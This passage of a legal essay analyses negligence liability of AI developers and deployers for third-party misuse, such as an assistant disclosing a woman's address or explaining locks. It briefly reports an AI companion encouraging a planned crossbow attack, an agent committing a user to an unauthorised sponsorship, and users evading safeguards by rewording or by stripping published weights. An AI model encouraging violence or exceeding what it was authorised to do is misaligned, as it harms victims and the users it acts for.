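The law professor Robert Rabin's 1999 essay *Enabling Torts* named this kind of claim *negligent enabling*, which means carelessly making it easier for another person to commit a wrong. Rabin saw courts becoming more willing to treat it as a form of negligence. The Third Restatement's sections rest on a similar idea, that everyone must take reasonable care not to increase the risk that somebody else will wrongfully injure a third person. A jury decides whether the defendant failed to take that care and whether that risk came about, and then divides the damages. The Restatement's reporters, the scholars who drafted it, also wanted juries to hear claims that they thought judges had wrongly dismissed with talk of final causes.

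Goldberg and Zipursky answer that no such general tort exists. They begin with cases that the reporters' principle seems to cover. Someone cosigns a car loan for a friend who is prone to road rage, and the friend drives into a stranger. A woman meets a date at a bar where her violently jealous former boyfriend sometimes drinks, and the former boyfriend beats up the date. If carelessly enabling a wrong counts as negligence, the cosigner and the woman could both have to pay damages. In *Fiala v. Rains* (1994), Iowa's supreme court rejected a claim like the one against the woman, holding that people generally have no duty to prevent a third person from harming someone.

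Their main evidence is a long series of refusals:

- Most states that have considered the question hold that a person who sells or gives away a car is not liable for lending it to a bad driver, because the car is no longer theirs to lend.
- Courts have rejected claims against banks and parents who helped bad drivers pay for cars. In *Northcutt v. Chapman* (2004), an Illinois court accepted that a bank's loan had enabled the purchase and still refused to hold the bank liable.
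- New York's highest court rejected a claim that gun makers had marketed their products negligently, and in *Young v. Bryco Arms* (2004) the Illinois Supreme Court held that the shooters' crimes came between the sale of the guns and the injuries. Congress largely stopped such claims in 2005.
- In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers after terrorists used fertiliser in the bomb that damaged it in 1993. A federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of the claim, both because the makers had owed no duty and because their conduct was not a proximate cause.

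*Arcadian* is probably the most useful of these cases for an AI company that gives general answers. Fertiliser, like an explanation of locks, is useful to many people, and its maker doesn't know which buyer is dangerous. The case is less helpful to the deployer that disclosed the address. The fertiliser makers sold an ordinary material that the bombers then turned into a weapon, whereas the assistant directly gave the attacker ready-to-use information about one identifiable woman.

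A defender of the reporters could explain many of the refusals differently. A bank that lends money for a car, for example, may not have been careless, and then the borrower's choice would not matter. Goldberg and Zipursky anticipate this objection and reply that the courts in several of these cases based their decisions on duty or proximate cause. They also point out that juries normally decide whether someone was careless, so judges would need some further reason to decide it themselves for a whole category of defendants. They add that a plaintiff could sometimes produce good evidence of carelessness. Phone makers, for example, could have supplied a hands-free kit with every phone, but courts still dismissed claims against them by the victims of distracted drivers.

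Another example is a ski resort that carelessly marks an expert slope as suitable for beginners. A novice discovers the mistake and sees a safe way down, but carries on for the thrill and breaks his legs. Goldberg and Zipursky expect most courts to reject his claim against the resort even though his choice was foreseeable, and they infer that a later choice can still make an injury the doing of someone other than the careless party. The inference is weaker when a third person makes the choice, because the victim, like the woman in the address case, has not accepted the danger as the skier did.

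They do allow claims against remote actors on three grounds. The simplest is that the defendant's conduct was dangerous even without anyone else's wrongdoing. A motorist who carelessly leaves his wrecked car jutting into the road endangers pedestrians even if everyone else drives well, so he remains liable if a second careless motorist hits the wreck and is deflected into someone. This ground does not fit the address case, because disclosing an address is physically dangerous only if somebody misuses it.

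Someone who hires an attacker, or knowingly and substantially helps with the attack, is also responsible for it, as if the two had acted together. The deployer did not know what its user intended, so it probably is not responsible on this ground either.

That leaves an affirmative duty to protect the victim from a third person, which usually depends on a relationship. Railways must protect their passengers, and prisons must take care not to release violent people wrongly. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take steps to warn a person a patient has targeted. But the therapists there had legal authority to seek the patient's confinement. A deployer can close an account but can't confine anyone, and it usually has no relationship with the victim. The woman would have to persuade a court to recognise a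 new duty. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that courts have the power to do that, and deny only that courts have already done it for everybody.

The Third Restatement does give judges some control. Comment h to section 19 concerns their review of duty before a claim of this type goes to a jury. A judge who thought cosigners should never be liable for a borrower's driving could hold that they owe no duty, instead of pretending in each case that the bad driving was unforeseeable. Such rulings would avoid some of the strange results that Goldberg and Zipursky predict, though section 7 reserves them for exceptional classes of cases. They would not satisfy Goldberg and Zipursky, who want rules that determine when a duty exists and have criticised the reporters for treating duty as an undefined power to take cases away from juries.

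The many refusals Goldberg and Zipursky cite are real, but they date from 2009 or earlier. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court called it well established that the general duty of care includes not exposing people to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. The reporters' principle is therefore close to American law, at least in California.

The broadest recent summary, by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, also favours the reporters, with reservations. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, whose key findings are reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), states that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a third party to cause harm if the misconduct was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require it to have been especially foreseeable, and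 others may refuse liability even when it was. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect that states could divide over AI misuse as they have over guns.

They also identify evidence that each side would use on foreseeability. Experts have publicly discussed the misuse of AI, and leading developers take significant precautions against it, which suggests that misuse is foreseeable. A company could reply that many of the predicted harms are new and have never happened. This reply has weakened since 2024 for the kinds of misuse that have led to lawsuits. Precautions also affect whether a company breached its duty. If most companies use a safeguard, a jury will usually see a company's failure to use it as strong evidence of negligence.

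Whether the attack ends either company's liability in the address case depends heavily on the state, so a careful lawyer could not promise the companies or the victim a particular outcome. The company in the general-answer case is safer in almost every state, because it wins under the reporters' approach if it acted reasonably and under Goldberg and Zipursky's approach if it had no special duty.

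### Whether a hosted model is sold or lent

Goldberg and Zipursky's account leaves room for one established claim that might apply to an AI service, *negligent entrustment*. Someone who controls a dangerous object must not let another person use it if they know that person is unfit to do so. In some states, having reason to know is enough. The object is nearly always a car or a gun, and the typical defendant lends a car to a drunk friend.

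Liability depends on continuing control. A car's owner can refuse to lend it and, in principle, can demand it back, but has no right to decide who drives it after selling it. In the best-known exception, *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a woman gave her grandnephew money for a car although she knew that he had no licence and abused drugs or alcohol. The Vermont Supreme Court allowed his injured passenger to sue both her and the dealer. Goldberg and Zipursky place *Vince* at or beyond the edge of the doctrine. They also report that Maryland's highest court later explained *Kahlenberg v. Goldstein*, in which a father bought his son a car, as depending on the father's control over a son who lived with him.

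A hosted model resembles the lent car because the user never owns it, and the company keeps control of the model and his account while he uses it. Publishing a model's weights is more like selling or giving away the car. If courts followed the car cases strictly, a developer could avoid this form of liability by giving up control of its model, which would reward the kind of release that is harder to correct.

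The comparison with lending has a serious weakness, though. The company can withdraw its service, as a lender could, but it can't take back the woman's address, which is what the user uses to injure her. The user may close the chat and attack her a week later, when the company's control over the model can't prevent it.

Control matters more in a long conversation. Suppose a user asks over several days for the woman's address, then her routine, then when her neighbours are away, and his messages become steadily more threatening. After each message, the company can still refuse the next request. Its position is much closer to that of someone who leaves the keys with a friend who is visibly getting drunk.

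Entrustment also requires that the company knew, or perhaps should have known, that he was unfit. A single question from a stranger reveals very little about him, so entrustment would not fit the simplest form of either example case. His stored conversations may reveal more, but the courts in the car cases never had to decide whether a company knows something merely because its computers have stored it.

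Finally, a court would have to regard the assistant as dangerous in the relevant sense. In *Dennis v. Timmons* (1993), a South Carolina court refused to hold a couple liable after they left a screwdriver under their mobile home and a thirteen-year-old threw it into another boy's eye. The court considered a screwdriver a common household object, dangerous only when misused. An explanation of how locks work seems similar. An assistant that can locate private people is harder to classify because it is harmless in most conversations but could be very dangerous in a few.

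### People the law cannot deter

Grady's *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) offers a different explanation of when liability reaches a remote actor. Negligence law influences people who have money to lose and the judgment to think ahead. It has little effect on those Grady calls "free radicals", such as children, people with serious mental illness, criminals and members of anonymous crowds. Courts therefore behave as if they want solvent, responsible people not to encourage free radicals.

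One of his examples is *Dixon v. Bell* (1816), in which a man sent his thirteen-year-old servant to fetch a loaded gun, and she shot a child while playing with it. An English court upheld the verdict against the man. Another is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable.

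Grady thinks the outcome would almost certainly have been different if Bill Gates had been racing for the prize, because someone with assets and good judgment can be held responsible himself. Similarly, in a 1909 Illinois case, an electric company's negligence caused a wire to fall onto the pavement, and a police officer knocked it towards a passer-by with his club. The company was not liable, but Grady expects that it would have been if one of the children nearby had done the same thing.

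The defendant must also have provided special encouragement, beyond the temptations of ordinary life. A man who shows a roll of banknotes while paying a bill would probably not be liable if a thief stole it and knocked someone down while fleeing, because thieves have many other equally tempting opportunities. For the same reason, Grady writes, most courts now refuse to hold drivers liable when thieves steal their cars and hit someone.

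This explains the difference between the two example cases fairly well. Both users are criminals who probably can't pay damages. An explanation of locks gives no special encouragement to commit a crime, but a reliable account of one woman's address and routine could, because such information may be quite rare. Evidence that the information was easy to find would therefore help the deployer on this issue as well as on causation.

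A chatbot can literally encourage a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told an AI companion about his plan, and it had responded with approval and reassurance. The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. An assistant that urges on a disturbed user is much closer to the radio station in *Weirum* than one that only answers his questions.

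Grady's theory describes the pattern of results, but courts seldom give his reasons for them. Goldberg and Zipursky explain *Weirum* without those reasons. They treat the station and the teenagers as participants in one activity, much like two drivers in a street race. Their reading gives the woman in the address case little support, and considerably less than Grady's does, because the deployer and her attacker were not engaged in a common activity.

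The later conduct of someone other than the user could also end a company's liability. In *Pittsburg Reduction Co. v. Horton* (1908), a company carelessly discarded live blasting caps and a child found them. His parents knew that the caps might be live but let him keep them, and another boy was injured. An Arkansas court held that the parents' conduct ended the company's liability. According to Grady, this was because a responsible person with a duty to act had recognised the danger and recklessly ignored it.

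A developer could make this argument against a deployer. If the deployer's managers had known for weeks that the privacy filter was off and had done nothing, the developer might escape liability for relying so heavily on the filter. The argument should fail if an engineer turned the filter off and forgot about it, because in Grady's account of modern law, ordinary forgetfulness by the later person leaves both liable.

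### The English test

English lawyers ask whether there was a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. The leading case is *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970). Three officers were supervising seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, who were working on an island. Five of the boys had escaped before. The officers went to bed, contrary to their instructions, and the boys took a yacht and collided with another, whose owners sued the Home Office.

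The House of Lords allowed the claim, rejecting the Home Office's argument that the boys' own wrongdoing broke the chain of causation. Lord Reid reasoned that a later human act breaks the chain unless it was "very likely to happen", rather than merely a foreseeable possibility. If the act was likely, he did not think it mattered whether it was innocent or criminal, because crime is often a likely result of carelessness.

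Taken literally, this test is harder for victims to meet than the California instructions. The officers could see that the boys would probably try to leave, because they had escaped before and boats were moored nearby. Few people who ask for a stranger's address go on to attack her, so the deployer could argue that an attack was possible but well short of very likely. It could not argue this if the user had already written that he wanted to hurt her.

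Grady doubts that liability should require the same probability for every kind of harm. He suggests that a smaller probability should be enough when the possible harm is worse, and an attack may kill someone, whereas the boys were likely to damage property. The officers also had custody of the boys, which Goldberg and Zipursky would regard as a separate reason for liability. Neither company in the address case has anything like that custody.

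### Users who get past the safeguards

AI companies have another argument when the user had to defeat a safeguard, for example by lying about his purpose, disguising his request or altering a downloaded model. A company can argue that it is less responsible for what the user did because he broke its rules and overcame its precautions before committing a crime.

The user who evaded the safeguard behaved worse, and there may be good reason to punish him for it. Krook proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, but he would still make developers liable for some public harms. In a civil claim, evading a safeguard does less to relieve the developer of liability than it might seem to. The attack was already a deliberate crime, and if that doesn't break the chain of causation, it is not obvious why an earlier lie to a chatbot should.

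Evasion matters more to whether the company was careless. If the safeguard was as strong as a reasonable company would have made it, and only a skilled and persistent user could have defeated it, the victim will struggle to prove breach. The company then wins without needing a superseding cause. If users could defeat the safeguard with a simple rewording that the company's own testers had already tried, the company was arguably careless because users would do the same. Under section 449, a user's act can't excuse the company if the likelihood of that act is what made the company careless.

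The RAND paper takes a similar view of what care requires. It advises developers to install reasonably robust safeguards and to release potentially dangerous systems in ways that minimise the chance of third parties removing those safeguards, so it treats removal as something a developer should plan for.

A developer that publishes its model's weights will therefore find it especially hard to claim surprise, because Casper and colleagues reported thousands of models with disabled safeguards. It would do better to argue that publishing the weights was reasonable despite this risk because everyone else benefits from them.

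## What has to be foreseen, and how precisely

*Foreseeability* is whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated a kind of harm, so a lot depends on how specifically that kind is described. If a service has many millions of users, somebody will almost certainly misuse some answer, but hardly anyone could predict that a particular user will attack a particular person. Similarly, a developer that publishes its model's weights can hardly claim that it never expected anyone to remove the safeguards, though it can claim that it never expected a particular user to break into a particular house. The victim's lawyers will describe the harm broadly, the company's lawyers will describe it narrowly, and the court has to choose between the two descriptions.

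### Duty, breach and scope of liability

A court may have to decide what had to be foreseeable, and how precisely, three times in one case. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and the scope of liability (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A judge decides whether there was a duty of care, and a jury normally decides breach and scope.

Judges have disagreed about the role of foreseeability in duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). In that case, a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to someone in her position. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes a general duty and a jury should consider foreseeability at a later stage.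 Arizona and Wisconsin now leave foreseeability out of duty. Most states keep it, but a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, on which Abungu relies, found that they don't agree on what must be foreseeable. Most judges examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, while courts in only a handful of states consistently ask whether a general type of conduct creates a general type of danger.

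The California Supreme Court favours the general approach. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Company* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and Adelelmo Cabral was killed when his pickup veered off the road into the trailer. The jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the truck driver. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports and Cases in Brief*, the court wrote that duty depends on the whole "category of negligent conduct", so it considered whether to exempt every driver who stops beside a freeway, and refused. It left details such as the reason for stopping to the jury. The decision partly addressed a criticism of the state's judges in *Abusing “Duty”* (2006), that rulings of "no duty" were multiplying in California, especially in its lower appeal courts.

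California judges are more demanding when the danger is a crime against a customer on business premises. They weigh how foreseeable the crime was against the burden of preventing it, and a heavy burden may require a high degree of foreseeability, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court*. If judges treated AI services the same way, the woman in the address case would have the easier argument, because withholding private addresses burdens people much less than withholding explanations of locks.

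When jurors decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, they consider how likely and how serious an injury looked beforehand, and what precautions were available. They don't ask whether anyone could have predicted the exact injury. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless.

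When jurors decide the scope of liability, they compare the actual injury with the risks that made the conduct careless. Abungu reports that courts pay closer attention to the details on this question. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

How a court describes an incident can decide the case, as it nearly did in *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (Colorado Supreme Court, 2023). Jose Garcia tried to help a taxi driver whom a drunk passenger was punching. The passenger beat Garcia, stole the cab and ran him over with it. The jury found that the cab company should have fitted safety devices such as a partition, awarded Garcia $1,605,000 and put 45% of the fault on the company. An appeal court divided the seven-minute incident into three crimes, and held that the company could have foreseen the assault but not the theft of the cab or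 its use as a weapon. The state supreme court restored the verdict. It thought a jury could see a single assault that escalated, and the company did not have to foresee precisely how Garcia would be injured.

### Four descriptions of one burglary

In the general-answer case, the company's position changes completely with the description of what it had to foresee.

| What the company had to foresee | Could it? | Result if a court used only this description |
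|---|---|---|
| Some user will misuse some answer | Yes, almost certainly | The company can never call a crime unforeseeable |
| Someone will use an explanation of this lock to break into a house, and may hurt a person inside | Yes, though it is rare | The company probably owes a duty and the injury is within scope, so the result depends on breach |
| This user intends to break into a house | Not from his question | The company wins unless he revealed his plan |
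| This user will injure this man that night | No | The company wins even if the user said that he was a burglar |

The broadest description makes foreseeability useless as a limit on liability, while the narrowest would excuse almost everyone, including careless drivers, who don't know whom they will hit. The second description is closest to what courts usually say they require for scope of liability, and to what California requires for duty. The third matters mainly to breach, because a careful company would answer a user differently if he had revealed a plan to cause harm.

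Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes two ways of deciding whether an injury was foreseeable enough. Under the stricter approach, the risk of that injury must have been enough by itself to make the conduct careless. Under the other, which Kowert calls the modern trend, the injury only has to be one of the risks that together made the conduct careless. Suppose the user in the address case had burgled the woman's empty home. If the danger of burglary alone would not have justified a privacy filter, she would lose under the stricter approach. She could still win under the modern one, because burglary is among the reasons for having the filter.

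Kowert's main example is *Derdiarian v. Felix*. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court let the jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen such an accident, because the contractor did not have to anticipate its "precise manner".

Judges still have much freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay. A judge who thinks it absurd to sue a company for explaining a lock can reject the claim by defining narrowly what had to be foreseen, though it would be more candid to say that explaining the lock was reasonable.

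### Why near-certain misuse need not be careless

Judge Learned Hand's formula is a common way to analyse breach. Under this formula, omitting a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Here the precaution is refusing to explain the lock, and most of the burden falls on innocent users.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a million people a year ask the question, and five of them use the answer in a burglary that injures someone. Each injury is equivalent to a loss of $200,000. A refusal would stop only one in ten of these burglars, since the others would find an explanation elsewhere. Each innocent user would also have to spend a few minutes looking elsewhere, a loss worth $1.

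Refusing everyone would prevent half an injury a year on average, which is worth $100,000, but would cost innocent users about $1 million, so a reasonable company would answer. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of them will injure somebody is still over 99%. With ten million users this chance would be even higher, but the costs and benefits of refusing would both be ten times as large, so the company should still answer. Misuse is nearly certain because there are so many users, but whether answering is careless depends on how the costs and benefits of refusing compare for each question.

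Let m be the share of people asking who would misuse the answer, s the share of those whom a refusal would stop, L the loss from each injury, and c the cost of refusing an innocent user. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

m × s × L > (1 − m) × c

For the lock, the left side is 10 cents and the right side is about $1. Misuse would have to be about ten times as common, at one question in 20,000, before a careful company would refuse everyone.

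The result is different for private addresses. Suppose one request in 10,000 for a private person's address and routine leads to an attack, each attack causes a loss of $500,000, and refusing would prevent half of them. Refusing then prevents $25 of harm per request. It might cost each innocent user $5, because an old friend's address is harder to find elsewhere than an explanation of a lock. The company should still refuse, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 people asking mean no harm.

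Some scholars reject this kind of arithmetic for physical injuries. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, a law professor who thinks tort law should prevent such injuries as far as reasonably possible rather than defer to cost-benefit analysis. On this view, a million small inconveniences might matter less than one broken skull. But refusing to answer can also endanger people, such as a tenant who wants to know whether her lock is safe. Deciding what is "reasonably possible" also still requires some judgement about the burden a precaution imposes.

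The company's own profits would be a poor measure of what is lost when its AI system refuses a request. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that many of AI's benefits go to people other than the companies that build or deploy it, and that these benefits help make its use reasonable. A company that ignored the benefits to others would refuse too often. Herbosch also warns that an AI system can become impractical if it raises too many false alarms.

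### Abungu's proposal for autonomous agents

Abungu is mainly concerned with claims that never reach a jury. In states where judges examine the details of an injury when deciding duty, a developer could argue that nobody could have predicted exactly how its system would fail, and the judge could dismiss the claim. He writes about autonomous agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little or no human supervision. In one of his examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies.

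Abungu thinks developers should not be able to defend themselves by saying that such systems are opaque and unpredictable by nature. He argues that developers made them so through "abstraction choices", which are decisions about what a design specifies and what it leaves out, and that developers gain from these choices. He takes the idea from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar. A developer could use explicit rules or simple decision trees, which people can follow, but chooses a large neural network because it performs better. It could also specify more of the system's behaviour, but instead sets a goal and lets training find ways to reach it.

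He would apply this at the duty stage, according to how each state's judges now treat foreseeability:

- In states such as Oregon, where judges effectively presume it, nothing would change.
- In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but may reject it for policy reasons, they would do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a duty would threaten national security or create a substantial risk of physical harm to others.
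- In states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case, they would treat as foreseeable any personal injury resulting from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of the developer's agent. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.)

The victim would not have to trace her injury to a particular design choice. The rule would apply only to claims against developers and would not cover purely financial losses. Juries would still decide breach and scope case by case. A court could no longer rule against the hospital patient's family just because the exact scheduling error was unpredictable, but the family would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

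One objection to Abungu's view is that opacity is normal throughout the industry. He replies that courts have sometimes found a whole industry's customs careless. Esper and Keating object that a duty to prevent unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that making a duty easier to establish might encourage safer designs.

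A harder objection to answer is that nobody can yet build an equally capable system whose workings people can follow. Developers may then have to choose between an opaque system and none, and according to Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), current law does not treat declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. Abungu's proposal still partly holds because it concerns only duty. He needs to show that developers knowingly accepted the unpredictability, and he can let the jury decide whether that was careless.

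The proposal fits disclosed information less well. The word "misuse" covers both example cases, but Abungu limits the proposal to levels 3 and 4, the top two of a five-level scale of autonomy. A level 3 system plans its own sequence of steps, and a level 4 system can also write and run its own code. An assistant that searches several websites and works out a woman's routine might reach level 3, but one that explains a lock using only its training would not.

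Abungu's justification is also a reply to a developer who could not predict what its *model* would do. In the general-answer case, the model did what everyone expected, and only the user's conduct was a surprise. A leaflet with the same explanation would have helped the user just as much. The justification works better in the address case. If the developer says it could not tell when its model's trained caution about addresses would fail, Abungu can reply that the developer chose to build a system whose caution nobody could guarantee. That reply does not apply to the deployer's engineer, who did not need expert knowledge of neural networks to know what would happen with the filter off.

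Extending the rule to ordinary assistants would also deprive a company whose assistant explained how a lock works of one argument for having the claim dismissed early. The company could still win before trial if no reasonable jury could find it careless. Victims might gain less than Abungu hopes. By his own account, courts look more closely at the specific injury and chain of events when they decide the scope of liability, so a developer could then repeat the argument it lost at the duty stage.

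### Whether the general type of harm is enough

Weil had already argued for a broad view of foreseeability at the scope stage. As Abungu summarises it, a developer should be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm. Herbosch makes a similar argument about breach, writing that negligence requires only "that a category of harm be foreseeable". He thinks people who see AI's unpredictability as a fundamental problem for negligence law exaggerate how exceptional the technology is. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise argues that AI has not displaced foreseeability.

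*Garcia* and *Derdiarian* support this view, but someone still has to choose the category. Herbosch thinks the category will be clear because current AI systems are limited to specific tasks. A diagnostic tool may produce a wrong analysis, for example, and a self-driving car may crash. A general-purpose assistant isn't limited in this way. The only category broad enough for everything it might help a criminal do is "crime", which is hardly narrower than the first row of the table. It makes more sense to choose the category by the type of answer. Stalking and assault are foreseeable results of giving strangers private addresses, and burglary is a foreseeable result of explaining locks.

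In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. Yao is responding to Lior, but the objection applies equally to Weil and Herbosch. In the address case, both the developer and the deployer could foresee that a stalker might ask for an address, but a jury couldn't decide from that alone how much each should pay.

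The objection is correct, but it concerns a separate step. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that a victim could potentially sue every company in the chain, with fault then divided among those responsible. For that step, Herbosch suggests that a deployer's responsibility should increase with its understanding of the system.

Yao would use the saved record of an interaction to find where the AI system departed from what the user had authorised. This works well for one of Yao's examples, in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The method is much less useful when an assistant gives a stalker an address, because the assistant has done exactly what he asked.

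### What a conversation adds

The record can still be evidence of what the company had reason to expect, because an assistant's user may reveal why he is asking. The author of a book about locks, by contrast, usually knows nothing about a particular reader.

Suppose the user writes that he wants to get into his former wife's flat while she is asleep. The average for a million lock questions is no longer a good guide to the risk he poses. If even one in 50 people who write this would go on to injure someone, refusing prevents an average of $400 of harm per request on the earlier figures, at a cost of about $1. Some of the other 49 may be joking, angry or writing a thriller, but the company doesn't need to be sure which of the 50 is dangerous before it declines to help.

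Repeated questions are more ambiguous. A user who rewords a refused request five times may be determined to hurt someone, or may just think the refusal was silly. Participants in the computer security trial described earlier sent several follow-up messages after refusals, even though they were only doing an exercise. The order of the requests can be more revealing than their number, as in the earlier example of a user whose requests escalated over several days.

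When a user asks an AI system about a named person, the name reduces the possible victims from everyone to one person. This matters most in states where judges ask whether harm to the particular plaintiff was foreseeable. But the name doesn't show what the user intends, because people looking for old friends also give names.

An assistant with memory can connect remarks that seem harmless on their own or that the user made far apart. A man may threaten a woman in March and ask for her address in June without mentioning the threat. Yao notes that some personal agents now keep memory across sessions. Such an agent may have the threat available when it answers the request for her address.

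Weak signals can also be worth acting on. Suppose that a filter flags four of the five people in a million who would use the lock explanation to injure someone, but also flags 1% of the innocent users, or about 10,000 people. Refusing everyone it flags costs the innocent users about $10,000 in total. If refusing a burglar stops the crime one time in ten, the filter prevents $80,000 of harm on average. So the company should use the filter even though it flags 2,500 innocent people for each dangerous one. The same figures would not justify a more intrusive response, such as reporting everyone flagged to the police.

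After an attack, it is easy to read too much into the record. Lawyers will search months of messages for the few that now look sinister, and they may leave out thousands of similar messages from people who did nothing. Abungu notes that courts try to avoid hindsight by considering only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Weil argues on AXRP that when juries estimate the risks of an AI system that has failed, they should treat the failure as evidence of what its makers should have known, but not give it too much weight. A company could help a jury by showing how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

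### Whether the company knows what the model has read

A model may process a threat that no employee sees. If the user had made the threat to a human adviser at the company, a court would ordinarily treat what she learned in her job as the company's knowledge. That rule comes from agency law, and a model is not a legal person who can act as an agent. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman proposes rethinking vicarious liability and the legal classification of autonomous machines, which could bring a model's position closer to an employee's. Without such a change, a company can argue that it did not know about the threat until a person read the conversation.

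If courts accepted that argument in every case, a company could be held to know less after replacing its advisers with a model, even though it would then have a fuller record of what users wrote. The opposite rule would also be unreasonable, because a company with a billion users would be held to know every joke, lie and line of fiction they had ever typed, and lawyers could present any of it as a warning.

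In negligence cases, courts can mostly avoid choosing between these rules, because a company is responsible for what it *should* have known as well as what it did know. Courts can ask what a reasonable company would have designed its systems to notice and how those systems should have responded. If the company's own filter flagged a threat and the assistant gave out the address anyway, it hardly matters that no employee had read the message. If the assistant uses what a man said one day in March to recommend a film for his daughter in June, the company will struggle to explain why the assistant could not also have used the threat he made that same day. But if the company kept no memory between conversations, to protect users' privacy, it has a much better excuse for missing the connection.

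Companies should not be able to reduce what they ought to know by not looking. Rane (2026) argues that the foreseeability of AI harms depends largely on how diligently a system's creators investigate it, and that the people best able to foresee harmful behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. Evidence of what a company knew in general may be easier to find. In *Garcia*, the cab company's safety manual warned drivers about homicidal passengers, and its general manager admitted that a stolen taxi could injure pedestrians. An AI company's test reports and usage policies could similarly show what it knew.

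Companies already find it hard to avoid responsibility for what their chatbots tell people. The law firm Jones Walker draws this lesson from a ruling in a consumer dispute over a misrepresentation, though the ruling does not bind American courts. Yao explains that California's AB 316 also prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Neither the ruling nor the statute settles whether telling something to a chatbot counts as telling the company.

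That question matters more for claims that require actual knowledge, such as a claim that the company knowingly helped an attacker. A stored message that nobody read probably isn't enough for those claims, and that seems right, because the accusation is that someone understood what the attacker was doing and helped him anyway.

The developer and the deployer may also hold different records, so one may have had a warning that the other never received. If the developer published the model's weights and so saw no conversations, the victim would have to show that, at the time of release, the developer should have expected general kinds of misuse that were likely and serious enough to make the release careless.

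## How the law treats those who supply information and instructions

### The broker who sold a work address

In *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (Dalianis, 2003), New Hampshire's highest court ruled on a case very like the address case, with human investigators in place of the assistant. In 1999 Liam Youens placed a series of orders with Docusearch, an internet information service, for details about a woman named Amy Lynn Boyer, including her social security number for $45, her home address for $30 and her work address for $109. A subcontractor got the work address by telephoning Boyer and lying about who was calling. Five weeks after Docusearch gave Youens the address, he drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself. Her estate sued, and a federal judge asked the state court whether a broker owes any duty to the person whose details it sells.

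Dalianis began with the ordinary duty of care and the competing rule that private citizens need not protect one another from criminals, because people may normally assume that others will obey the law. New Hampshire makes exceptions for special relationships, duties the defendant took on voluntarily, and special circumstances, such as when the defendant has created "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". The court therefore asked whether selling personal details creates a foreseeable risk of crime, and considered stalking and identity theft. Nobody disputed that stalkers sometimes hire investigators to find their victims. Dalianis cited an estimate that stalkers target about a million women and 371,000 men in the United States each year.

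The court concluded that an investigator or information broker must take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client, especially when the broker doesn't know the client or why he wants the information. In New Hampshire, then, it would not help an AI company much to say that the user was a stranger who gave no reason. Youens had a website where he wrote about stalking and killing Boyer, but the duty didn't depend on anyone at Docusearch having seen it.

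The court held that a work address isn't private if the public can readily observe it, so the estate could not claim that Docusearch had intruded on Boyer's privacy by obtaining hers. It made no such exception to the duty of care. The deployer in the address case might therefore defeat a privacy claim by showing that the woman's address was public, but still owe her reasonable care.

Public availability would still matter to causation, and Youens's orders show how specific the evidence can be. He had given Boyer's home address to Docusearch in July, so selling it back to him in September probably made no difference. The work address, which was the one he used, was harder to find. Docusearch failed to fill his first order for it and refunded his money, and it filled the second only by deceiving Boyer.

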